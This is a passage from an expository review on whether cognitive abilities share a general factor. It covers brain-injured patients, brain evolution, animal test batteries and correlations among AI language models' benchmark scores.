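McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, applied the same idea to ten imaginary tests and eight unrelated abilities. When an ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the tests did not correlate on average. When each ability affected most tests in the same direction, the average correlation was 0.43, and it rose to 0.72 when the effects were more consistent still. With the most consistent effects, a common method of analysis produced a single component in 90 of 100 simulated data sets, although the scores depended on eight abilities. Simulating a single shared ability gave correlations of similar strength, 0.66 on average, so these results are not evidence for separate abilities over a single one.

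Real patients also show both patterns at once. Sozer and colleagues found that a model with *g* and several specific abilities described their patients' scores better than one with only correlated abilities. Some of that *g* may reflect the size of the injuries, since larger injuries harm more abilities. The researchers describe two patients with low visuospatial scores. One had an injury on the right, average *g* and a specific spatial deficit, while the other had an injury on the left, low *g* and no specific spatial deficit. The visuospatial score alone could not distinguish them, so a clinician would have needed more tests to predict their other abilities.

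Neuropsychologists use both correlation and dissociation to estimate what a patient has lost. Few patients took a reasoning test before their injury, so Woolgar and colleagues used a test of reading aloud irregularly spelled words, an ability that often survives brain damage. Among 33 healthy people, this score and age together correlated about 0.7 with scores on each of two reasoning tests. The researchers could therefore predict how well a patient would have reasoned without the injury and compare that with the patient's current performance. The estimate is rough for any one person, because about 8 percent of healthy people would score at least one standard deviation below their predicted score. It also fails for people with aphasia, whose reading may no longer indicate anything about their remaining reasoning ability.

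## Did abilities evolve together or one by one?

Arm and leg length are correlated among people today, yet natural selection lengthened human legs and shortened human arms. Abilities that are correlated today may likewise have separate evolutionary histories. Biologists understand how physical traits become linked or unlinked better than they understand how mental traits do.

### How genes link traits

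Many genes affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. A mutation in the gene for fibrillin, a protein in connective tissue, can cause long limbs, a displaced eye lens and a weak aorta. Pleiotropy makes traits respond to selection together. If the lengths of an animal's front and hind legs have a genetic correlation of 0.8, and a breeder selects only for hind legs until they are one standard deviation longer, the front legs will lengthen by about 0.8 standard deviations.

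A link between front and hind leg length helps an animal that runs on four legs of similar length, but hinders one that would benefit from longer hind legs and shorter front legs. The biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in 1996 that complex organisms can keep adapting because most of a gene's effects fall within a group of traits that serve the same function. For example, a mutation that improves the jaw rarely damages the eye. They called such a group a module, and proposed that modules could form when selection weakened the links between groups or added links among traits that had varied independently.

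In 2010 Nathan Young, Wagner and Benedikt Hallgrímsson found that arm and leg length are less closely correlated in humans and apes than in monkeys that walk on four legs. They concluded that the link had weakened in an ancestor that humans share with apes, which later made it easier for human legs to lengthen while the arms did not. Some correlation remains, so a correlation within a living species doesn't prove that selection always changed two traits together.

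### Do brain regions grow together?

In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the sizes of brain regions in 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores such as shrews and hedgehogs. One factor, closely tied to total brain size, accounted for more than 96 percent of the variation. The regions that handle smell were the main exception.

Finlay and Darlington explained this by the order in which neurons form, which is much the same in all these mammals. The cells that produce the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, keep multiplying until late in development. If development lasts longer, every region ends up larger, but those that form late grow most. Selection for any single ability would then tend to enlarge nearly the whole brain, and other abilities might improve as a by-product. Biologists call this concerted evolution.

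Robert Barton and Paul Harvey replied in 2000 with evidence for mosaic evolution, in which selection enlarges some brain regions and not others. After accounting for the size of the rest of the brain, they found that the neocortex was about five times as large in primates as in insectivores. Strongly connected regions also tended to change size together, independently of other regions.

Both findings can be true because these brains differ so much in total size. A human brain weighs more than ten thousand times as much as a small shrew's. Suppose that one standard deviation in the size of a region, on a logarithmic scale, is a tenfold difference. If brain size accounts for 96 percent of the variation, the remaining scatter has a standard deviation of √0.04 = 0.2 of that, which is a factor of 10^0.2 = 1.6. Two species with the same total brain size could then differ about sixfold in the size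 of a region, if one were two of these 1.6-fold steps above the predicted size and the other were two steps below.

Later studies have also found both patterns. In 2012, Reinhard Hager and colleagues reported on more than 10,000 mice, whose brains differ far less in total size. The sizes of seven brain regions had little or no correlation with one another, and different genetic variants influenced each region. In 2022, Erika Schumacher and Bruce Carlson compared fish that generate electric fields with fish that don't. Region size generally followed brain size, but the cerebellum was larger than expected for brain size in three lineages that had independently evolved the ability to generate electric fields. It seems that development makes it easy for the whole brain to grow but selection can still enlarge one part. A larger region doesn't necessarily mean a better ability, so researchers also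 compare what animals can do.

### Do some species do better at everything?

One way to compare species is to count published reports of clever behaviors, called innovations. In 1921, for example, people near Southampton saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream, and in 1953 a young Japanese macaque began washing her potatoes. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews research based on such reports, which include more than 2,300 innovations by birds.

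In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland combined five measures for 62 primate species: innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception, and extracting food from places such as shells or bark. The first principal component is *G*, the general factor across species. It captured 65 percent of the variation between species, compared with 20 percent if the five measures were unrelated. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the measures, roughly twice the average among the four tests in the Scottish sample.

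Differences in research effort could produce a *G* even if species didn't differ in intelligence. Suppose scientists watch chimpanzees for 10,000 hours and a little-known monkey for 1,000. If the two species are equally clever, there will be about ten times as many published reports of innovation, tool use and deception by chimpanzees. Across many species, the counts of all three behaviours would rise and fall together.

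Researchers correct for this by predicting a species' number of reports from how often scientists have studied it, then measuring how far the actual number is above or below the prediction. According to Lefebvre, macaques lose their high rank for innovation after this correction, but chimpanzees and orangutans remain 4 and 3.5 standard deviations above the primate average. The correction can remove a real difference, since scientists may study a species more because it is clever. It also doesn't correct the counts if observers more readily describe an ape's behavior as deception than a lemur's.

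Laboratory results are a useful check because the number of field reports doesn't affect them. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined nine types of experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. A general factor correctly predicted which of two groups would do better 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This factor correlated with the *G* from field reports. Bird families with more innovations also made fewer errors in reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two options has food and then has to switch when the food moves to the other.

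Much of the primate evidence comes from a few species. Chimpanzees account for 60 percent of recorded innovations, and chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys together account for 96 percent of tool use. If these abilities all evolved once, in an ancestor of the great apes, its descendants would look like several independent cases. But Lefebvre argues that high rates of innovation evolved three or four times among primates, and capuchins and apes have evolved separately for more than 40 million years. Crows and their relatives also combine frequent innovation with tool use. Because these groups are so distantly related, a single ancestor is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

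*G* could still consist of separate abilities that the same way of life favored. Group living, for instance, might favor both deceiving others and learning from them. We can't decide the question from brain size, which explains only about 13 percent of the variation in innovation among bird families and 13 to 18 percent of the variation in the primate measures. Some species also excel in only one area. Burkart and colleagues note that marmosets and tamarins outperform capuchins and squirrel monkeys in social tasks but do worse in tasks involving physical objects.

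In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) avoided some problems of combining old studies by using comparable procedures for every species. They analyzed how 99 apes and monkeys from seven species performed on 17 tasks in four areas. The animals had to resist a tempting but useless action, remember where food was, follow hidden food as cups changed places, or choose the cloth or string that would bring food within reach.

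General differences between species accounted for 17 percent of the variation, and differences specific to particular areas accounted for another 17 percent. The remaining 66 percent was error. These figures imply that a species' true standing in one area correlates 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.17) = 0.5 with its true standing in another. Spider monkeys were unusually good at choosing the right cloth or string, and orangutans at resisting temptation. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

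The estimates are imprecise, and different people tested different species. When Amici and colleagues analyzed only the three monkey species, all tested by the same person, differences particular to one area still accounted for 13 percent. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the general effect is also modest because the seven species are too similar in *G*. Amici and colleagues doubt that this similarity explains why their result differs from Deaner's. But a narrow range lowers correlations among species just as it does among employees, so the correlation could be higher across primates as a whole.

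### Do individual animals differ in general ability?

Chimpanzees could be better than lemurs at everything even if the chimpanzees that remember best are no better than others at using tools. To find out whether a species has a general factor of its own (*g*), researchers have to give many individuals the same set of tasks. Burkart and colleagues list several such studies, including these:

| Animals | Tasks | Result |
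|---|---|---|
| 241 laboratory mice | 5 | First component captured 38% |
| 60 laboratory mice | 6, plus 3 control tasks | First component captured 19%; no *g* |
| 30 rhesus monkeys | 6 | First component captured 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two factors; no *g* |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | *g* |
| 68 border collies | 6 | *g* accounted for 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | First component captured 34% |

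The result for the robins is weaker than it looks. If six tasks were unrelated, the first component would capture 17 percent of the variation in a very large sample. In a sample of 16, it would capture about a third on average, nearly the same as in the robins, because some tasks will correlate by chance. The directions of the loadings are more informative, since all six would have the same sign in only about one in 32 studies if the tasks were unrelated.

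The 48 percent figure for the monkeys partly reflects aging. Some of the monkeys were young adults and others were 29 or older, and scores on the component declined with age. Age makes height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren in the same way.

The two chimpanzee studies used versions of the same test battery but reached opposite conclusions about *g*, and Burkart and colleagues think differences in analysis are partly responsible. The study that found no *g* had assigned tasks to areas in advance. In the other study, a general factor appeared in the direct analysis but seemed to disappear when the researchers divided the shared variation among several factors, as Thurstone's method had done with human tests.

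The evidence is strongest for laboratory mice. Mice with a high *g* are also better at ignoring distractions and at working out what an unfamiliar item means by ruling out the familiar ones. Amici and colleagues object that nearly all the tasks in the usual mouse batteries involve navigation. If so, *g* may partly reflect spatial ability. The tests of attention and reasoning partly answer that objection.

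In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, 11 tasks that included reaching around a transparent barrier, comparing quantities and extracting food from a puzzle. Loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. On average, the factor accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in a task, compared with 38 percent in the study of 42 human tests. The researchers calculated each loading as the square root of a share of variation, so none could have been negative, and the positive loadings are weaker evidence for a general factor than the comparison with random data. The factor correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better 64.5 percent of the time, and only about 2 percent of random data sets produced a higher figure.

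Rochais, Schradin and Pillay found no sign of *g* in wild mice (*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, 2023). They tested up to 143 mice in a South African semidesert on attention, opening lids, escaping from a box, learning which of two doors was open, relearning when the open door changed, and going around a transparent wall to reach food. No two scores were significantly correlated. The first component accounted for 20.4 percent of the variation, about what would be expected from six unrelated scores in a sample of this size.

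Some of the tests were very unlikely to reveal a correlation. About 90 percent of the mice got the best possible score on the escape box, and 63 percent never looked at the moving light used to measure attention. Only 63 mice took the test with the transparent wall.

Rochais and colleagues also examined which mice survived the dry season. Mice that did well with the escape box and the transparent wall lived longer, those that opened more lids died sooner, and the composite score did not predict survival. This would suggest that selection acts on particular abilities and not on general ability. However, the four significant results came from 24 tests, where about one would be expected by chance, and all four were only just significant.

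Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, ran four experiments with colors or odors. Each bee first learned that one of two signals meant sugar. In the reversal task, the signals then swapped meanings. In the combination task, each of two new signals meant sugar when it appeared alone but not when they appeared together. These are the correlations between the tasks:

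| Bees | First task and reversal | First task and combination | Reversal and combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 flying, colors | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 22 flying, odors | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 140 restrained, colors | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 89 restrained, odors | – | 0.33 | 0.15 |

All four correlations in the last column are positive, though none is statistically significant. They average about 0.19, which chance would produce only about 3 percent of the time. The analysis excludes bees that failed the first task, which narrows the range of ability and probably lowers the correlations. Finke and colleagues suggest that bees may specialize in one of the harder tasks, but a weak general ability fits these results about as well. That ability may not extend across the senses, since an earlier study by the same group found no clear correlation between learning colors and learning odors.

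The bees are close to the average for animals. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in nonhuman animals and found an average of 0.185, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.29. At that level, about 35 percent of animals that score 2 standard deviations above average on one task would be below average on another, so one test of a mouse or a bird gives very little information about its other abilities.

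### What else could make animals' scores agree?

An animal may fail a task because it isn't hungry, is afraid of the apparatus or has noticed something more interesting, whereas a person taking a vocabulary test knows what the tester wants. If hunger accounts for 20 percent of the variation in performance on each of two tasks that otherwise have nothing in common, the scores will correlate at 0.20. That is slightly higher than the average correlation Poirier and colleagues found, so a modest effect of motivation could explain all of that average.

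Researchers have mistaken differences in motivation for differences in ability before. In several studies, female marmosets and tamarins solved more problems than males. Burkart and colleagues explain that the males spent more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for each animal's attention to the task, the males did just as well.

Boldness is another possible cause, because a bold animal approaches every new apparatus sooner. In a study of 43 mice, Louis Matzel and colleagues measured fear, stress, activity, running speed and balance as well as learning. Mice with a high *g* explored more but weren't less fearful by direct measures. In a later experiment, anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more but didn't improve their learning. This is good evidence that fear doesn't explain *g* in laboratory mice, but few studies of other species have included such checks.

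Scores on different tasks can also correlate because the tasks all require the same kind of learning. Many animal tests train the animal to associate a signal with food, so an animal that forms associations quickly will do well on tests that are supposed to measure memory, color vision and self-control. The resulting factor would be real but much narrower than general intelligence.

van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, showed how much can depend on the choice of tasks. They gave 31 young pheasants nine tasks and found no general factor. They then analyzed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 sets produced a significant factor that explained 28 to 35 percent of the variation. Chance would be expected to produce about four. A team that happened to use one of the 14 sets could have reported *g* in pheasants.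 The birds were also a select group, because only 31 of the 200 chicks that hatched completed every trial. The rest may have included the least motivated and the most timid.

Unreliable scores have the opposite effect and can hide a real *g*. van Horik and colleagues found little consistency even between tasks designed to measure the same ability. In 2018 Maxime Cauchoix and colleagues estimated that when the same animals repeat a cognitive task, the repeatability of their scores is typically only 0.15 to 0.28. If the tasks in Poirier's analysis had a reliability of 0.28, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise the average correlation from 0.185 to 0.66. This is only a rough guide because the two analyses covered different studies. Still, the low average could reflect either a strong general ability that the tests measure badly, or no general ability and a little shared motivation.

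### Inherited modules and learned ones

Burkart and colleagues argue that many animals have general intelligence and ask why it would evolve. A special-purpose module, such as a squirrel's readiness to bury nuts, needs little brain tissue and works without much learning. A general learner needs a larger brain, which uses a lot of energy and takes longer to mature. The animal may also learn the wrong things, or learn the right ones too late.

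One hypothesis is that learning from others makes the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks. A young orangutan that watches its mother doesn't have to discover for itself which of thousands of plants are edible. In species that depend on such learning, a little extra brainpower reliably leads to useful skills, so selection can favor it. The hypothesis predicts that learning from others and general intelligence will evolve together, as the correlation between innovation and social learning across primates suggests.

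The argument also depends on distinguishing two origins of fast, automatic skills. Primary modules, such as kittens' tendency to pounce on small moving objects, are inherited and appear in nearly every member of a species. Secondary modules begin as slow, effortful learning and become automatic with practice. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. Reading, described in the previous section, is a human example.

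A fast and effortless skill is therefore poor evidence of an inherited module. Burkart and colleagues suggest comparing populations of the same species, because learned skills should vary between them. They also suggest having animals of another species raise the young. If the young then behave like their foster species, the behavior can't come from a primary module.

Even if all the chimpanzees in a group are good general learners, some may have spent years cracking nuts and others fishing for termites. Their scores on the two skills may then not correlate, even though both skills depended on general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend leaving tool use out of test batteries in favor of simpler tasks, such as reversal learning. This is reasonable, but it also gives defenders of *g* a way to explain away a missing correlation. In a commentary on the article, Ruben Arslan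 and colleagues complain that it reports no species in which an adequate search for *g* has clearly failed. Without such cases, researchers cannot test whether social learning explains why some species have *g* and others do not.

Like Shuker and colleagues, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch object to inferring a general ability from correlated scores. In another commentary, they propose that harmful mutations could produce *g* without any general intelligence. Random changes to a complex system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to lower them all. Suppose that 100 genes affect an animal's memory and 100 affect its sense of direction, with 20 genes in both groups. If mutations in all these genes are equally common and equally harmful, the two abilities will have a genetic correlation of 0.20, even if each has its own module.

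In support, Arden and Zietsch cite evidence that people who inherited more identical stretches of DNA from both parents tend to have lower cognitive scores. Inheriting identical stretches exposes the effects of harmful recessive mutations. But harmful mutations cannot explain *G*, because differences between species mostly come from changes that spread through whole populations. Arden and Zietsch suggest that larger brains or better-insulated nerve fibers could have improved many separate abilities at once. They also reject the claim that selection acted mainly on *G*, because selection can act only on actual traits of animals.

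Martins and Di Paolo (2017), in *Hierarchy, multidomain modules, and the evolution of intelligence*, consider the choice between isolated modules and a single general capacity (*G*) too simple. Their example is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibers that connects language regions in the human brain and differs markedly in other primates. A new connection between existing regions could change several abilities at once without changing all of them, which neither view describes well.

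Burkart and colleagues accept that inherited modules and general intelligence coexist, so the remaining disagreement is about why individuals' scores correlate. Arslan and colleagues propose testing animals that range from highly social species to solitary ones, perhaps including octopuses, and measuring health and body size as well as cognition. If harmful mutations are the main cause, healthier animals should tend to score higher, and solitary species should show a positive manifold too. If Burkart and colleagues are right about social learning, the correlations between abilities should be stronger in species whose members learn more from each other.

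## Do AI systems' scores on different tests rise and fall together?

Researchers look for a general factor in mice by giving many mice the same set of tasks. They can study AI in the same way, with AI models as the test-takers. The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate how closely the columns correlate. Almost all the models in these studies are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems.

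However, developers often publish many slightly altered copies of one model, so a sample of thousands of models can contain much less information than a sample of thousands of people. Most of the tables also have gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that three factors, which together accounted for 82 percent of the variation, described the scores best: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, which is predicting the next word of ordinary text. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as there was above the Thurstones' primary abilities. The analysis had hardly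 more models than tasks, and it fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Also in 2023, David Ilić reported in a preprint on 1,232 models that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, selected their sample more carefully. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed those with nearly identical scores or names, which left 591. On 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge, the average correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. Later papers sometimes misattribute the preprint's 85 percent figure to this study.

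By these figures, models' abilities are more strongly correlated than people's. Ilić and Gignac report an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between human mental tests. But the weakest and strongest models in such a sample differ far more than most people do, and a wider range of ability raises correlations. The 66 percent is close to the 65 percent that Reader and colleagues found across primate species, which also differ a great deal.

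### What newer models' scores show

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, has compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models' scores. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

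Some of these correlations come from as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 by chance about 12 percent of the time, so the median is much more trustworthy than the correlation for any one pair.

Two studies from 2026 used a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model itself under the same conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional work or multistep computer tasks. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.79, and the first principal component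 captured 79 percent of the variation. Because the two studies share a data source, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had collected scores separately.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published scores from many sources for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These scores covered only 23 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In the largest subsets with no missing scores, two factors accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. The researchers also hid some scores and tried to reconstruct them from the rest, which worked best when they described each model with two numbers.

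Epoch AI's earlier analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first principal component that captured about half of the variation in scores, with positive weights on the main benchmarks. The second component, which suggests what a second number might measure, had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on some benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

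This second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It is more plausible because it matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding and computer tasks, but it may reflect one company's habits rather than an ability that varies among models in general.

### Putting every model on one scale

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number can summarize each model fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this idea. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that was designed to compare models that had never taken the same tests. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, because the old model would fail everything on today's benchmarks and the new one would get everything right on the old ones. But models released in between have taken some of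 both, so their scores can be used to compare the old model with the new one.

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent, one at 160 should score 88 percent and one at 170 should score 95 percent. Going from 130 to 140 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 160 to 170 adds only 7. The original analysis estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

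The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. Although the values look like IQ scores, 100 is not the human average, and the scale has no maximum.

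Only the differences between values on the scale are meaningful. In theory, a 10-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though equal rises may not be equally useful or equally hard to achieve. A model's value can also change slightly when results for other models are added, because the method estimates all the values together.

This procedure would assign every model a single number even if abilities were unrelated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities and say they assumed a single number for simplicity. How closely the formula reproduces the scores is better evidence that they rise and fall together. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average, although those scores had also gone into the estimates.

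The formula's errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than it predicted on a software-repair benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A highly specialized model can score low on the index even if it is excellent at its specialty.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that models' abilities went together most closely around 2023 and have since begun to separate. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 22 of them had scores on all four of his main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. He divided these models into four periods:

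| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the laboratories all trained ever larger models on more text in the second period, so their models improved at everything at once. The laboratories' approaches then diverged, with some building models that reason at length before answering and others specializing in code.

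The fall from 92 to 64 percent is large but unreliable, because the last period has only four models. Four unrelated benchmarks given to four models would produce a first component of about 60 percent on average, because scores from so few models easily line up by chance. With three models, as in the first period, the figure would be a little over 70 percent. Krakauer warns that the last period has too few models for a statistical test. In the analyses he could test, the first component was always larger than chance would produce, and the second never was.

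The comparison between the two middle periods is more reliable. With a graduate-level science benchmark added, seven models in each period had complete scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent, which corresponds to a drop in the average correlation between benchmarks from about 0.90 to about 0.71.

Krakauer attributes this fall to real divergence, since each period is too short for models to have improved much within it. But a narrower range of ability could have the same effect. By the earlier range formula, halving the spread among the models would lower a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.72. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and models close to the maximum have less room to differ. With only seven models, chance could also explain much of the change.

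Newer models do better at nearly everything, so pooling old and new ones raises the correlations, as it does with children of different ages. To account for this when he analyzed models from all periods together, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analyzed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent on the five benchmarks and from 93 to 81 percent on the four. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore still tend to do so on the others.

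Zhu found something similar in the newer data. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, and removing its influence lowered the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 or more that Zhu had predicted before running the analysis.

Krakauer also looked for specialization by removing the first component, which represents a model's overall level, and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but removing the overall level nearly guarantees such an average. Each model's five remainders add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks,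 the average correlation between the remainders would be about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another.

Scores in competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated positively (0.59), as did scores in school arithmetic and programming (0.53). The differences between pairs suggest that models have somewhat different strengths, although 19 models can give only a rough picture of them.

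### Why the percentages differ so much

These studies give very different impressions of how much a general factor explains:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The number of benchmarks has a small effect on the share of variation in scores that the first principal component captures. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. At a correlation of 0.73, it is 80 percent with four benchmarks and 75 percent with 17.

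Missing scores can matter more. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 suggests that the first component should explain about 75 percent of the variance, but its own analysis found about half. That analysis used a partly different set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and many models had not taken all of them. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. Such estimates can weaken real correlations or create false ones, so the low figure isn't good evidence that abilities are less closely related than the other studies suggest. Studies that include only models with complete scores don't need these estimates, but they lose most of their sample. Zhu began with 421 versions of models and ended with 96, mostly prominent ones that someone had paid to test on every benchmark.

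Different methods of analysis can give different results from the same scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks that ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In a typical analysis, the first principal component captured 76 percent of the variation. When Kearns divided the variation the tasks shared among five factors, the largest accounted for 72 percent of that shared variation. After he transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped way they rise with capability, the largest accounted for only 41 percent. Dividing shared variation among several factors can hide a general factor, as Thurstone's method can. The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that kept eight factors.

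How strongly models' scores correlate depends on the choice of tests, as it does for pheasants. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that only required predicting the next word of a text. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to do worse on those tasks but better on reasoning, which helps explain why the average correlation was lower than in later studies. Most benchmarks in the later studies consist of text. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles, the scores correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.7, but including more visual tests might well weaken the general factor.

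The choice of models may matter most. Nearly every system in these tables is a language model designed to do many things. No leaderboard of this kind includes AlphaGo, which defeated the world's best Go players but could only play Go. Adding a few hundred programs that each excel at one game or one scientific problem would lower the correlations sharply and could make some negative. The general factor in these studies therefore describes only how general-purpose language models differ from one another.

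### When does a factor deserve the name of a capability?

Researchers often name a factor after the tests with the highest loadings on it, as Burnell and colleagues did with "reasoning". Whether the name is justified depends on construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies two standard requirements from psychology. Tests of the same capability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with tests of other capabilities. If a benchmark of competition mathematics correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability, even though the models can do mathematics.

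By this standard, there is only a little evidence for separate capabilities. Epoch AI's figures of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them narrowly meet both requirements. Zhu's four benchmarks of paid work fail the second. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other, and they did not form a separate factor after Zhu removed the influence of release date. A company that chooses a model by its "professional work" score may therefore be choosing mostly by the model's general level.

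Kearns argues that the general factor shouldn't be called a capability, because it is largely a stand-in for model size. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and three factors replaced the dominant one. The first involved simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning steps and a feel for language, and the third keeping track of changes over many steps.

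The three factors are plausible, but they don't result from accounting for size. When Kearns ran the analysis on the transformed scores without any information about size, the split was almost the same (41, 37 and 14 percent, compared with 41, 36 and 14 when size was included). Size explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. Among models of equal size, the correlation is still 0.48, about as high as the average between human mental tests.

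The general factor must also meet the second requirement, which is harder for it to do because a general factor is supposed to be related to every test of ability. Researchers would have to show that it differs from things that affect all scores but aren't abilities. Every task in Kearns's data was multiple choice, so a model that handled that format badly would have done badly on all 19, much as an animal that isn't hungry does badly on every task with a food reward. Ilić and Gignac chose the name "artificial general ability" over "artificial general intelligence" for a similar reason. They could not tell whether high-scoring models were better at solving new problems or had learned more of what the tests asked.

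## Why do AI systems' scores correlate?

A language model that does well in mathematics usually also does well at coding. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, mathematics, coding and office work are separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one, but they improve them all at about the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

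AlphaGo could only play Go. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they outperformed specialized programs at many language tasks.

### Two explanations for the same scores

A table of benchmark scores can look the same in both worlds. Suppose that in the deep world, each of a model's scores is the sum of its general ability and a remainder specific to that test. If general ability has three times the variance of each remainder, the correlation between any two tests is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

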